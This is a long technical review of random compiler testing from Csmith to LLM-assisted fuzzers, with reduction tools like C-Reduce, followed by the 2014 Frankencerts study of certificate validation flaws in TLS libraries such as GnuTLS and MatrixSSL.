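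An optimisation typically analyses the program, checks that a change is safe, and makes the change. The safety check was the most common source of error. One version of LLVM simplified (x==c1)||(x<c2) to x<c2 when the constant c1 was smaller than the constant c2, since x<c2 then covers both cases. But the check compared the constants as unsigned numbers. With c1 = 0 and c2 = −3, it treated −3 as 4,294,967,293, so LLVM made the change and the compiled program gave the wrong answer whenever x was 0.

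When Yang and colleagues announced the paper in a blog post, a reader asked whether programmers could avoid such bugs by keeping to a safer subset of C, such as the one defined by the MISRA guidelines for critical software. Regehr doubted it, though he called his answer unscientific. He wrote, "My mental model for compiler bugs is that there is no model," and expected a program rewritten in a simpler style to look much the same by the time it reached the optimisers.

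### A million programs on 21 compiler versions

Yang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC. They compiled a million random programs with each version at five optimisation levels, which took 20 machines about a week and a half. They counted a test only if every compilation finished within five minutes and every compiled program finished within five seconds. The table compares the oldest and newest versions.

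| | LLVM 1.9 | LLVM 2.8 | GCC 3.0.0 | GCC 4.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 4.556% | 0.0022% | 9.105% | 0.0003% |
| Distinct internal errors | 27 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong-code rate | 0.2058% | 0.0002% | 0.0416% | 0.0054% |

The improvement was not steady, and LLVM's wrong-code rate reached 7.5% in one of the versions between these two. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many bugs, because a single common bug can cause most of the failures. The low rates in the newest versions are also hard to interpret, because developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith exposed, so it was bound to find fewer. Yang gives this as one possible explanation, along with a general improvement in the compilers and the limits of what Csmith could reach.

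### Size, variety and code coverage

Small random programs find few compiler bugs. Yang and colleagues ran Csmith for 24 hours on each of several ranges of program size and repeated the experiment five times. Programs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, which averaged 81 kilobytes, exposed the largest number of distinct crashes. The team suggests that large programs reduce the time spent starting the compiler and combine more features. Above this size, Csmith and the compilers became too slow. Because developers want small test cases, the testers had to shorten each failing program before reporting it, and the reduction tools of the time often introduced undefined behaviour.

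The variety of the tests mattered more than their number. In a five-day comparison on GCC versions, Yang ran each generator on an identical 32-core machine and counted the crashes with different error messages. One of the generators was Quest, which Christian Lindig wrote to test how functions pass arguments.

| Generator | Programs tested | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Quest | 439,375 | 26 |
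| Randprog | 510,878 | 76 |
| Csmith without loops or branches | 852,644 | 73 |
| Csmith without loops | 657,946 | 89 |
| Csmith | 283,696 | 114 |

The full version of Csmith found the most crashes, although it produced the fewest programs. In a separate one-week test with default settings, Csmith found 86 distinct crashes and McKeeman's generator found 9.

Yang and colleagues expected random programs to reach parts of the compilers that the official test suites missed. They measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, for the test suites alone and with 10,000 Csmith programs added. The random programs raised GCC's line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%, and its branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%. The gains for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, were even smaller, and they called the overall result negative.

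Coverage shows that a line has run, but not that it works for every value. A test could run LLVM's faulty safety check with c1 = 3 and c2 = 5 and get the right answer, and the line would count as covered. Only an unusual pair such as 0 and −3 exposes the fault. The authors suspected that line and branch counts were too crude to capture what Csmith was doing. Yang later found that coverage by random programs almost stopped rising after three hours, while Csmith went on finding new crashes for days. He also pointed out that developers often add a shortened version of a failing program to their test suite, so the baseline already included some tests derived from Csmith's earlier finds.

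### Developers who fix bugs

A common bug makes rare ones harder to find. If one bug affects 1 program in 100 and another affects 1 in a million, the common bug causes 10,000 failures for every one caused by the rare bug. When a compiler crashes, the error message usually helps to tell bugs apart, but a wrong checksum does not, and the group had no automatic way to match failing programs to bugs.

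Yang and his colleagues therefore reported one miscompilation, waited for the developers to fix it, and then tried another of their saved failing programs on the repaired compiler. If that program still failed, they had a different bug to report. This procedure depended on prompt repairs. LLVM's developers often fixed a bug within hours and usually within a week. GCC's were slower at first but gradually caught up. Yang attributes LLVM's higher share of reported wrong-code bugs to its team's speed, so the totals don't show which compiler was more reliable. The open-source developers also discussed their repairs in public, and the testers used what they learned to improve Csmith.

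The commercial vendors were much less welcoming, because the Utah researchers weren't paying customers and their findings could have brought bad publicity. Csmith found crashes and wrong code in each of the vendors' compilers within hours, but the researchers reported only a few bugs to each vendor before moving on. By 2012, they had reported eight bugs in ARM's compiler, three in Intel's and one in Microsoft's. These counts are low because the testing stopped early, so they don't indicate how many bugs the compilers had.

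### CompCert

CompCert's developers have used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the source program. In 2011, the proofs didn't cover every step from source file to machine code.

Csmith found bugs in the parts of CompCert that its proofs did not cover. CompCert 1.6 miscompiled a function that returned `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should be true, but CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which made −1 a very large value and the result false. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to C's rules for converting between integer types.

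Another problem came from an assumption behind the proofs. For functions that needed a lot of memory, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The proof was sound, but it relied on a formal description of the processor that left out this limit. In this case the assembler, which converts the instructions into binary form, rejected the number, so no wrong program resulted.

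Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which had been proved correct, although they found many in the middle ends of the other compilers. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the proofs removed a whole class of bugs. But the tests were somewhat narrower than those for GCC and LLVM, because CompCert accepted only part of C and Yang had to switch off some of Csmith's features.

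### No two compilers with the same wrong answer

Yang and colleagues report that they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. They always got a clear majority, and it was never wrong. They say they would have noticed a wrong majority because they checked each failing program by hand before reporting the bug. They contrast their finding with Knight and Leveson's results.

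The observation is based on 95 wrong-code bugs, out of 281 bugs reported in GCC and LLVM. If each bug had a 5% chance of producing the same wrong output in another compiler, the chance of seeing no match among the 95 would be less than 1%. This calculation leaves out any bug that every compiler shared.

Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, whereas Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong outputs. If two compilers printed different wrong checksums for the same program, only Knight and Leveson would have counted a joint failure. Yang and colleagues' result therefore supports differential testing, but it doesn't show that compilers fail independently.

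Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of matching errors to differences in intermediate representation, the internal form into which a compiler translates a program before optimising it. Each compiler has its own representation, and most of the bugs were in the code that works on it. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard and easy inputs, the same C program becomes a different input for each optimiser, so a program that is hard for one compiler need not be hard for another.

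This is plausible, but the authors did not test it, and some of their other findings fit it less well. Yang notes that GCC and LLVM often had bugs in the same areas, including constant folding (working out constant expressions in advance), register allocation and loop optimisation. The LLVM bug with 0 and −3 needed a mixture of signed and unsigned arithmetic, and so did a GCC bug in which the compiler analysed an overflow incorrectly. Developers of both compilers evidently found similar things difficult, even if they made different mistakes. The six front-end bugs in CompCert also fit the hypothesis poorly. They concerned C's own rules, which every compiler has to follow, yet no unrelated compiler gave the same wrong answers. If front-end bugs match as rarely as optimiser bugs, differences between intermediate representations can't be the main reason that wrong answers rarely match.

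Csmith was also unlikely to find the errors that compiler writers would be most likely to share. It avoids the obscure parts of the standard, where two people might misread the same sentence, and doesn't generate the trigraphs that many of McKeeman's compilers mishandled. Tests of those parts could find matching errors without contradicting the hypothesis, which is about optimisers.

An optimiser mistake that produced the same wrong output in two compilers with different intermediate representations would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis. It would also count against the hypothesis if compilers that share a representation had no more errors in common than compilers that don't. The wrong result that Cuoq got from both GCC and Clang is not a counterexample, because both compilers seemed to use LLVM's back end. The three-against-three split that Regehr found among C compilers could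 be one if at least two of the compilers on the wrong side were unrelated and the mistake was in their optimisers.

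## Compiler testing after Csmith, 2012 to 2026

Csmith worked best with programs of about 81 kilobytes, far too long for a bug report. John Regehr, who filed the Utah group's reports, at first shortened the programs by hand. In *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, he recalls that this delayed all the reporting, and that he could not have reported his roughly 500 compiler bugs without automating the shortening. C-Reduce, the tool he and his colleagues built, made it practical to report the bugs that later generators found.

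### Reducing a failing program

Most reduction tools build on delta debugging, which Hildebrandt and Zeller introduced in 2000. A delta debugger cuts a chunk out of the failing input and keeps the cut if the bug remains. When it can't remove any more chunks of one size, it tries smaller ones. The Berkeley version, which compiler developers used most, removed whole lines. It could do little to simplify an arithmetic expression, and it could not remove a parameter from a function and from every call to that function in one step. It therefore stopped at programs much larger than those Regehr could produce by reducing the input by hand.

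C-Reduce shortens a program through a series of passes, each of which makes one kind of change. After each change, a script supplied by the tester checks whether the new program is still worth keeping. If it is, C-Reduce continues from there. Otherwise it restores the old program and moves to the next place where the change applies. It repeats all the passes until a full round no longer makes the program shorter. Passes that delete whole functions run first, because shrinking constants in a huge file could take days. Some passes make the program longer, for instance by copying a function's body to the place that calls it, so that a later pass can delete the function. The 2012 version had more than 50 kinds of change, and later versions had 110 passes.

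The script has to check for undefined behaviour as well as the bug. A change can introduce undefined behaviour, and two correct compilers may then produce programs that print different results. If the script accepts such a change, every later step builds on it and the original bug is lost. For the following example program, suppose a compiler has the LLVM bug from the previous section, which wrongly simplifies `x == 0 || x < -3` to `x < -3`.

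```c
int printf(const char *, ...);

int f(int k)
{
    int x;
    int r = 5;
    x = k;
    if (x == 0 || x < -3)
        r = r + 2;
    return r;
}

int main(void)
{
    printf("%d\n", f(0));
    return 0;
}
```

A correct compiler produces a program that prints 7, and the faulty one produces a program that prints 5. A reducer might then try these changes in order:

| Change | Correct compiler | Faulty compiler | Decision |
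|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `r + 2` with `2` | 2 | 5 | Keep |
| Delete `x = k;` | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Undo, because the program now reads a variable that has no value |
| Remove the test `x == 0` | 5 | 5 | Undo, because the difference has gone |
| Use `k` in place of `x` and delete `x` | 2 | 5 | Keep |
| Replace the constants 5, 2 and 3 with 1, 0 and 1, one at a time | 0 | 1 | Keep all three |

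The function that remains sets r to 1, changes it to 0 if `k == 0 || k < -1`, and returns it. A script that only compared outputs might have accepted the second change, since the outputs could easily still differ. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar case in which GCC and Clang print different numbers even with optimisation switched off.

To catch such steps, Regehr and colleagues ran each candidate program in KCC or Frama-C, which can execute C code and report undefined operations. When they relied on compiler warnings and two common checkers instead, 12 of 41 programs that had exposed miscompilations had undefined behaviour after reduction. They thought a compiler team would stop trusting a tester after fewer bad reports than that.

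KCC and Frama-C sometimes disagreed about whether a program was valid, so the reduction runs also served as a differential test of the two checkers. Some disagreements exposed a few bugs in the tools. Others came from questions about the C standard that even experts could not settle, such as whether one expression may assign to two bit-fields that share a byte.

The table gives median results for the 41 miscompilation tests, with Frama-C as the checker for the Berkeley tool and C-Reduce.

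| Reducer | Size of the result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55,727 bytes | |
| Seq-Reduce | 11,097 bytes | 20 minutes |
| Berkeley delta | 6,559 bytes | 4 minutes |
| Fast-Reduce | 2,990 bytes | Under a minute |
| C-Reduce | 192 bytes | 7 minutes |

The group that developed Csmith extended it with Seq-Reduce and Fast-Reduce. Seq-Reduce changes some of the random numbers behind a program and has Csmith generate it again, so the result is always valid. This works badly when the faulty code comes late in the program, because an early change alters everything after it. Only C-Reduce consistently produced programs that the group would have put directly into a bug report.

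Reduction can still go wrong. A miscompilation has no error message to identify it, so the final program may expose a different bug from the original. C-Reduce also keeps any smaller file that the tester's script accepts, and a careless script may accept an empty one. Reducers that rely on such scripts also have uses beyond compilers. *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes reducers that also take into account how often an error occurs or how many instructions a program executes.

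### Why a fuzzer stops finding bugs

A fuzzer that has tested the same compiler for years finds fewer and fewer bugs, even if many remain. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) calls this saturation and notes that some bugs appear far less often than others. At 10,000 tests a day, a bug that one test program in a million triggers takes more than three months to appear on average. Once developers have fixed the common bugs, the fuzzer may find no bugs for weeks.

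Other bugs are very unlikely to be found because of how the generator makes its choices. For example, LLVM can simplify `(x | c1) ^ (x | c2)`, where c1 and c2 are constants. Suppose a generator picks each operator from ten and each variable from twenty, with equal probability. All three operators will be right 1 time in 1,000, and the two variables will match 1 time in 20, so only about 1 expression in 20,000 will have this form, even before accounting for the choice of constants. A bug in this simplification that also needs particular constants will hardly ever be triggered.

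In his post *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, Regehr discusses a generator that used static analysis to keep arithmetic valid, where Csmith relied on wrapper functions. The new generator had found eight bugs in GCC and five in LLVM, mostly simple errors in arithmetic that surprised him in such mature compilers. He thought almost any new generator would find bugs that Csmith missed, because writing one involves a hundred small decisions, such as how long to make functions and where to put parentheses. Some of these decisions affect which bugs a generator finds, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

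Fuzzers are hard to compare because developers fix the bugs that earlier ones find. The new generator found far more bugs than Csmith in a 12-hour test, but the oldest compiler tested dated from 2010, and developers had spent years fixing bugs that Csmith found. Regehr agreed that the comparison was not entirely fair, and a commenter pointed out that the new tool's advantage would shrink in the same way.

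### Deleting code that never runs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes how to make new test programs by altering existing ones. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. They may behave differently on other inputs. The compiler doesn't receive the test inputs, so it must translate both programs correctly for every possible input.

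The tool Orion runs a program on chosen inputs and records which statements execute. It then randomly deletes some of the statements that didn't. Since the deleted statements never ran, the new program must give the same output on those inputs, and if it doesn't, the compiler has a bug. This is a metamorphic test, so it needs only one compiler. The altered program also needs no separate validity check, because if the original is deterministic and free of undefined behaviour on the chosen inputs, so is the altered one.

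It may seem odd that removing dead code should expose anything. The following sketch is a simplified version of a case in which Orion caught GCC 4.8:

```c
int a, b, c, e;

int main(void)
{
    for (b = 4; b > -30; b--)
        while (c) {
            b++;
            e = a > 2147483647 - b;
        }
    return 0;
}
```

C sets global variables to 0 at the start, so `c` is 0 and the body of the inner loop never runs. Orion may therefore delete `b++`. While `b++` is there, `2147483647 - b` could change on each pass through the inner loop, so the compiler has to leave the subtraction inside. Once `b++` is deleted, the value stays the same throughout the inner loop, so GCC moved the subtraction outside to avoid repeating it.

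The outer loop now computed the subtraction on every pass. On the sixth pass, b is −1 and the result is too large for an int, which is undefined behavior in C. A later stage of GCC detected the overflow, treated it as a programmer error and generated a program that ran forever. The source code never performs this subtraction, and a correct compiler produces a program that stops immediately. Orion's deletions reduced the real test from 2,985 lines to 2,015.

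Orion also exposed a Clang bug that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning". It started with a test from GCC's own suite that every compiler handled correctly, and deleted several calls to `abort` that never ran. This made a function short enough for Clang to copy into its caller. One optimisation then turned the read of a three-byte structure into a single four-byte read. Another detected a read past the end of the structure and removed the code that filled the structure in.

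In eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM. About two-thirds of them (95) were miscompilations, compared with one-third of the bugs that Yang and colleagues had reported in the same compilers with Csmith. Orion still needed existing programs to alter, and Le and colleagues used Csmith's much more extensively than those from real projects and compiler test suites. They also tested CompCert and, like Yang and colleagues, found problems in its front end but none in the parts with proofs.

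Orion misses a bug that gives the original and the altered program the same wrong output. Its random deletions also produce only a small share of the possible variants. *Finding deep compiler bugs via guided stochastic program mutation* (2015) added insertions to the deletions and used a statistical search to make the programs more varied. Sun, Le and Su (2016), in *Finding compiler bugs via live code mutation*, then changed code that does run. For example, a tester can put a statement inside a condition that was true in the recorded run. By its own count, the Davis group has reported 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM over the whole project, and developers have fixed 1,007 of them. Later work on equivalent programs includes *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025), which aims the changes at particular optimisations.

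### Predicting what a program will print

Livinskii and Babokin, who worked at Intel, wrote a new generator, YARPGen, with Regehr. It avoids undefined behaviour without Csmith's wrappers, which can hide patterns from an optimiser.

YARPGen works out the value of every variable while it writes a test program. When an operation would be undefined for the current values, it substitutes a similar one. If a + b would overflow, it writes a − b, and if b is 0, it replaces a / b with a * b. If x is to be shifted by y bits and y is −1,000, it writes something like `x << (y + 1005)`, which shifts by 5. Its developers tested these substitutions on all 4-bit values and proved some of them for full-size integers with the SMT solver Z3.

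YARPGen puts the data in a separate source file. The compiler translates one file at a time, so it has to generate code that works for any values. If it knew the values, it could compute the whole result in advance, which would leave little to test.

YARPGen tracks the values in the programs it generates, so it could include the expected output in each test. The 2020 version compares compilers instead because this makes test cases easier to reduce. Nearly every reduction step changes what the program should print, so C-Reduce would have to correct an included output each time.

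YARPGen uses "generation policies" to delay saturation by making useful patterns more common. In some stretches of code it uses only bitwise operators, or mostly constants. It also stores expressions and repeats them later, to test the elaborate code compilers have for removing repeated calculations. For each program, it chooses new random values for 23 of its settings, so 85% of the variables in one program may be of type char and only 3% in the next.

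The authors tested the policies on nine crash bugs in LLVM, running YARPGen for 72 hours with the policies and 72 hours without them. Four of the bugs appeared only with the policies. Two common bugs appeared more often without them, and one of these occurred 27,922 times without the policies and 5,843 times with them. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the policies, because YARPGen itself had found all nine bugs. The authors started with 22 bugs but excluded 13 that did not reappear within 72 hours on a 32-thread machine, so some of the bugs YARPGen had found were evidently very rare.

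Loops were a weak point of the first version of YARPGen, because checking every pass for undefined behaviour takes too long. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2023), in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, solved this in two ways. In some loops every pass uses the same values, so YARPGen checks only one. In others the even and odd elements of an array hold different values, so it checks one pass of each kind. Such a loop might divide only by the even elements and multiply by the odd ones, so the odd ones can safely be zero. The new policies also deliberately produce typical loops, such as neighbouring loops that a compiler can merge. With these policies, LLVM applied the measured loop-related optimisations about nine times as often.

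The 2023 version of YARPGen can use its predictions of a program's output as the oracle. This was necessary for ISPC, an Intel language for parallel programs that has only one compiler. One of the bugs found there affected every mode of that compiler, so comparing the modes would not have exposed it. In principle, a prediction can also expose a wrong answer that all the compared compilers share, as long as YARPGen's arithmetic is right. Reducing the programs afterwards still required differential testing.

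The main campaigns compare as follows.

| Generator | Oracle for wrong code | What keeps programs valid | Bugs reported | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith, 2011 | Other compilers | Analysis and wrapper functions | More than 325 in 11 compilers | 3 years |
| Orion, 2014 | An equivalent program | Only unexecuted code changes | 147 in GCC and LLVM | 11 months |
| YARPGen, 2020 | Other compilers or optimisation levels | Known values and substitutions | 83 in GCC, 62 in LLVM, 76 in Intel's compiler | 2 years |
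| YARPGen for loops, 2023 | Predicted output or other compilers | Known values, repeated on each pass | 66 in GCC, 28 in LLVM, 28 in two Intel compilers | 3 years |

These totals can't be used to rank the generators, because each generator tested compilers that its predecessors had already helped improve. The totals also depend on how quickly developers fix bugs. LLVM's team was quick when Csmith was being used, but by 2023 it was often slow. Livinskii and Babokin kept only a few reports open at a time, so they reported fewer LLVM bugs than they could have. Generating the test programs took only 5% of processor time in the 2020 version and less than 1% in the 2023 version, and the compilers used most of the rest.

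Karine Even-Mendoza, Cristian Cadar and Alastair Donaldson built CsmithEdge, a version of Csmith with looser restrictions. It randomly omits some of Csmith's safeguards, then runs checkers to see whether the program is still valid. It also removes safety wrappers that the program does not need. CsmithEdge uses valid programs to compare several compilers, and invalid ones can still reveal compiler crashes. It found seven new miscompilation bugs that intensive testing with Csmith had missed. Livinskii and colleagues note that this line of work showed that the wrappers noticeably reduce a fuzzer's coverage and its ability to find bugs.

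### Whether the bugs matter

McKeeman's colleagues had complained that nobody would write the code in his tests. In 2019, Michaël Marcozzi, Qiyi Tang, Donaldson and Cadar examined this objection in *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?* They took 12% of the fixed miscompilation bugs that four fuzzers had found in LLVM. They compiled 309 Debian Linux packages, with more than 10 million lines of C and C++ in total, and checked for each bug whether the faulty compiler code took effect, whether it changed the resulting machine code, and whether the package then failed its own tests.

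Almost half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed the machine code of at least one package, usually in a very small part of it. Together, these changes caused only two test failures. The researchers studied some of the other changes by hand and concluded that they made no difference or would matter only in very specific circumstances. For comparison, the researchers included 18 bugs found by users or during attempts to prove parts of LLVM correct. Those bugs affected packages less often and caused one test failure.

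The study therefore gives little reason to think fuzzer-found bugs are less important than others. It suggests that a typical miscompilation bug in a mature compiler rarely harms ordinary software. But a package's tests cover only part of what it does, and widely used packages are the least likely to contain code that a compiler visibly mistranslates, because someone would already have noticed.

The bugs can also be judged by whether users run into them independently. Livinskii and colleagues report that this happened with about 10% of their LLVM bugs, affecting projects that include SQLite, Chromium and LibreOffice. Of the six LLVM cases they list, five were compiler crashes, which Marcozzi and colleagues did not study, and only the one affecting LibreOffice was a miscompilation. For GCC, Livinskii and colleagues knew of only one such bug from the 2020 campaign, but users rediscovered 13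 of the 66 GCC bugs from the 2023 campaign.

Crashes may dominate because users notice them immediately. When a program misbehaves in other ways, users usually suspect the program, and even experienced developers find it hard to trace the fault to the compiler. Regehr and colleagues believed that many compiler bugs go unreported for this reason. A fuzzer, by contrast, produces a short program that shows the fault. Livinskii and colleagues also found eleven cases in the 2020 campaign where developers had fixed only the symptom, so the reported program worked but other programs still triggered the bug.

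Fuzzer authors can make the bugs they find more relevant by choosing what to test. Livinskii and Babokin mostly used the common optimisation levels, because compiler developers often have little interest in bugs that need unusual options. GCC's developers fixed or took on all 66 bugs from the 2023 campaign, so they at least considered these bugs worth the effort.

### Language models as test writers

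A language model can write C code with features that nobody has programmed into a generator, but the code may be invalid, and generating it is slower and more expensive than with Csmith. Recent projects have dealt with these problems by using the model sparingly or by choosing an oracle for which validity matters less.

In 2024, Xianfei Ou and colleagues presented MetaMut, which uses a language model to write mutators, small programs that alter existing C code. Once the model has written a mutator, conventional software can apply it to any number of test programs without using the model again. The team obtained 118 mutators, which cost about half a dollar each, and used them to find 131 bugs in GCC and Clang. Developers confirmed or fixed 129 of these. The team mainly looked for compiler crashes, which are bugs even if the test program has undefined behaviour, so the programs did not have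 to be free of it. However, looking for crashes does not detect the silent miscompilations for which Yang and colleagues needed differential testing.

In *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (January 2025), Davide Italiano and Chris Cummins of Meta looked for missed optimisations that make compiled code larger. They had a model write and alter programs, then compared the size of the machine code that compilers produced. If one compiler or version generates much more code than another for the same program, it has probably missed an optimisation. The comparison doesn't need a known correct output, but a larger result isn't always a fault, so they used heuristics to pick out the suspicious cases. The method took fewer than 150 lines of code to implement, compared with Csmith's 40,000, and led to 24 confirmed bugs. They also applied it to Rust and Swift by changing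 the prompt and the compiler.

LegoFuzz, which Yunbo Ni and Shaohua Li described in August 2025, again targeted miscompilations. A model first writes small pieces of code with varied features. Conventional software then combines them into larger valid programs, so running more tests doesn't require more use of the model. Ni and Li found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, almost half of them miscompilations, although fuzzers had been testing both compilers for well over a decade.

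## Frankencerts and the certificate validation bugs of 2014

Compiler testers avoid invalid programs because C gives them no definite meaning. Invalid certificates, however, make good tests because certificate-checking software should reject them, and an attacker may benefit if it doesn't. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), by Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, describes tests of this software on eight million "frankencerts", artificial certificates assembled from parts of real ones.

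### What a TLS client has to check

When a browser or other client opens a TLS connection, the server sends an X.509 certificate containing its name and public key. Anyone can make a certificate with any name in it, so the client needs a reason to believe it. Certificate authorities provide one by signing the certificates of servers whose identity they have checked. Each client stores root certificates, which are the certificates of the authorities it trusts. Firefox had 144 root certificates at the time.

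A root authority often certifies an intermediate authority, which then signs the server's certificate. The client has to follow this chain from the server's certificate up to a root. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) set out the rules in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, the standard that engineers call RFC 5280. The main checks are:

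- **Signatures:** the authority above signed each certificate, and the chain ends at a trusted root.
- **Dates:** the current time lies within the validity period of every certificate.
- **Right to issue:** every authority's certificate has its "CA bit" set. It may also contain a path length, which limits how many more intermediate authorities can follow. With a path length of 0, there can be none.
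- **Name constraints:** an authority that may certify only names under enterprise.com, for example, has not certified any others.
- **Key usage:** each certificate permits what its key is being used for, such as signing other certificates or identifying a server.
- **Critical extensions:** the client recognises every extension marked as critical.
- **Hostname:** the server's certificate contains the name of the site the client wanted to reach.

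Most of these restrictions are in extensions, which are optional fields in version 3 of the X.509 format. A version 1 certificate has no field for the CA bit, so a client can't tell from the certificate whether its holder is a certificate authority. The client must not accept the certificate as an issuer unless it can confirm in some other way that the holder is an authority.

A client that skips one of these checks works normally with legitimate servers, so its users don't notice the flaw. But an attacker who controls a Wi-Fi access point may be able to pose as a bank's website and read everything the customer sends.

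Ordinary tests rarely exposed such omissions. Random bytes almost never form a readable certificate, so a simple fuzzer tests little beyond the parser. Writing certificates by hand is slow, and Brubaker and colleagues found only 9 to 64 certificates in each of the six library test suites they examined. Most differed only in details such as key size or signature algorithm. OpenSSL used two of its 44 certificates to test authentication, and all of GnuTLS's were version 3. Real certificates are plentiful, but they rarely contain the odd combinations that an attacker might choose.

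### Building a frankencert

The generator worked as follows:

1. The researchers scanned the internet for servers that accept HTTPS connections and saved their certificates. This produced 243,246 different certificates, almost a quarter of which had already expired.
2. They split the certificates into fields and listed every value they had seen for each kind of extension.
3. For a new certificate, the generator copied each field from a different, randomly chosen real one. The exceptions were the key, which it created afresh, and the issuer's name, which had to match the certificate above. If it didn't match, every library would stop there without checking anything else.
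4. It added up to ten random extensions with random values. For each one, there was a 5% chance that it switched the critical mark on or off.
5. It signed the result with the key of the certificate above.
6. It repeated steps 3 to 5 to build chains containing up to three frankencerts. At the top was one of two test roots, a version 1 and a version 3 certificate, which the researchers had told all the clients to trust.

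In step 4, the generator was as likely to choose a rare value as a common one. The collection contained 161,723 certificates with basic constraints, the extension that holds the CA bit and the path length, but only 13 different values for it. When the generator picked this extension, each value had a 1 in 13 chance, whether it came from one certificate or 100,000. Only 17 authority certificates in the collection had a path length, so choosing values in proportion to their frequency would hardly ever have tested the path length check.

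The generator also replaced some extension values with random data in a readable format. Sometimes it inserted a zero byte, which marks the end of a string in C and could make a library stop reading too early.

An attacker can't make frankencerts signed by a real root without the root's private key. A wrongly accepted frankencert is dangerous only if an attacker could get a certificate with the same defect, for instance by buying one or stealing the key of an authority with limited rights.

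### From 62,022 certificates to 15 causes

Brubaker and colleagues compared eight libraries: OpenSSL, NSS, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, PolarSSL, MatrixSSL, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle. They wrote a small client for each, following the sample code in its documentation. They had planned to include a ninth library, cryptlib, but found that it didn't verify certificate chains. In place of the check, they found a comment that most users outside web browsing "don't go for the commercial CA racket". They also tested five browsers (Firefox, Chrome, Opera, Safari and Internet Explorer) and the browser engine WebKit.

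A script presented each certificate to all the clients and recorded whether they accepted it, along with any error code. If the clients disagreed, the script put the certificate into a "bucket" with others that had produced the same combination of answers. In bucket 0-34-1, for example, the first client accepted the certificate, the second rejected it with code 34 and the third rejected it with code 1. The script took 25 seconds to test 200 certificates. At this rate, one machine would take about twelve days to test all 8,127,600, and the group had three machines.

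The clients disagreed on 62,022 certificates, which fell into 208 buckets. The script kept at most 512 certificates per bucket, so the true number of disagreements may have been higher. Brubaker and colleagues counted each bucket as one distinct discrepancy but traced all 208 to 15 underlying causes.

One flaw can produce many buckets because a certificate may have several defects. Suppose library A ignores dates, library B ignores key usage, and library C checks both, starting with the date. Each reports the first problem it finds.

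| Defect in the certificate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Accepts | "Expired" | "Expired" |
| Wrong key usage | "Wrong usage" | Accepts | "Wrong usage" |
| Both | "Wrong usage" | "Expired" | "Expired" |

Two flaws produced three buckets. In the last row, all three libraries rightly reject the certificate, so comparing only yes/no answers would have shown no difference. Comparing the reasons for rejection recovers some of the missing information. However, many libraries gave only a generic error, so Brubaker and colleagues limited their detailed comparison of reasons to the browsers and to OpenSSL, NSS, GnuTLS and OpenJDK.

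The main security flaws in the libraries were as follows.

| Missing or faulty check | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Whether the holder of a version 1 certificate is an authority | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL |
| Path length | MatrixSSL |
| Name constraints | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Key usage in an authority's certificate | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Key usage in a server's certificate | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
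| Extended key usage, a more specific list of purposes | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Unknown critical extensions | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Start of the validity period | PolarSSL |

Testing with the original collection of certificates could have exposed only three of these flaws, the one involving the start date and the two in checks on a server's permitted uses. The others required combinations that no real certificate in the collection had.

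### The version 1 flaw

MatrixSSL checked the CA bit only in version 3 certificates and let older versions through. GnuTLS's developers had intended to accept version 1 certificates for trusted roots and reject them further down the chain. They had one setting that allowed version 1 roots and another that forbade all version 1 authorities. In simplified form, the code was:

```c
/* While following the chain: */
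flags = flags & ~ALLOW_V1_ROOT;

/* Later, while checking one certificate: */
if ((flags & FORBID_V1) || issuer_version != 1) {
    if (!is_authority(issuer))
        return REJECT;
}
```

The first statement turns off the permission for version 1 roots, which should have made GnuTLS reject any other version 1 issuer. But the later code checks only the second setting, which is off by default. For a version 1 issuer, both halves of the condition are false, so GnuTLS continues without calling `is_authority`.

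Suppose the owner of shop.example has a version 1 certificate from a trusted authority, meant only to identify the shop's server. The owner uses its key to sign a false certificate for bank.example, intercepts a customer's connection to the bank and sends both certificates. GnuTLS verifies that a trusted authority signed the shop's certificate and that the shop's key signed the false one. It doesn't check whether the shop may issue certificates, so it accepts the false certificate.

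Jana (2014) reported the flaw to the developers on 11 February in an email thread titled *SSL certificate validation bugs in GnuTLS*. GnuTLS's maintainer, Mavrogiannopoulos (2014), confirmed and fixed it the next day. Lutomirski (2014), another participant in the thread, expected attackers to exploit the flaw widely. Mavrogiannopoulos thought this depended on whether certificate authorities still issued version 1 certificates.

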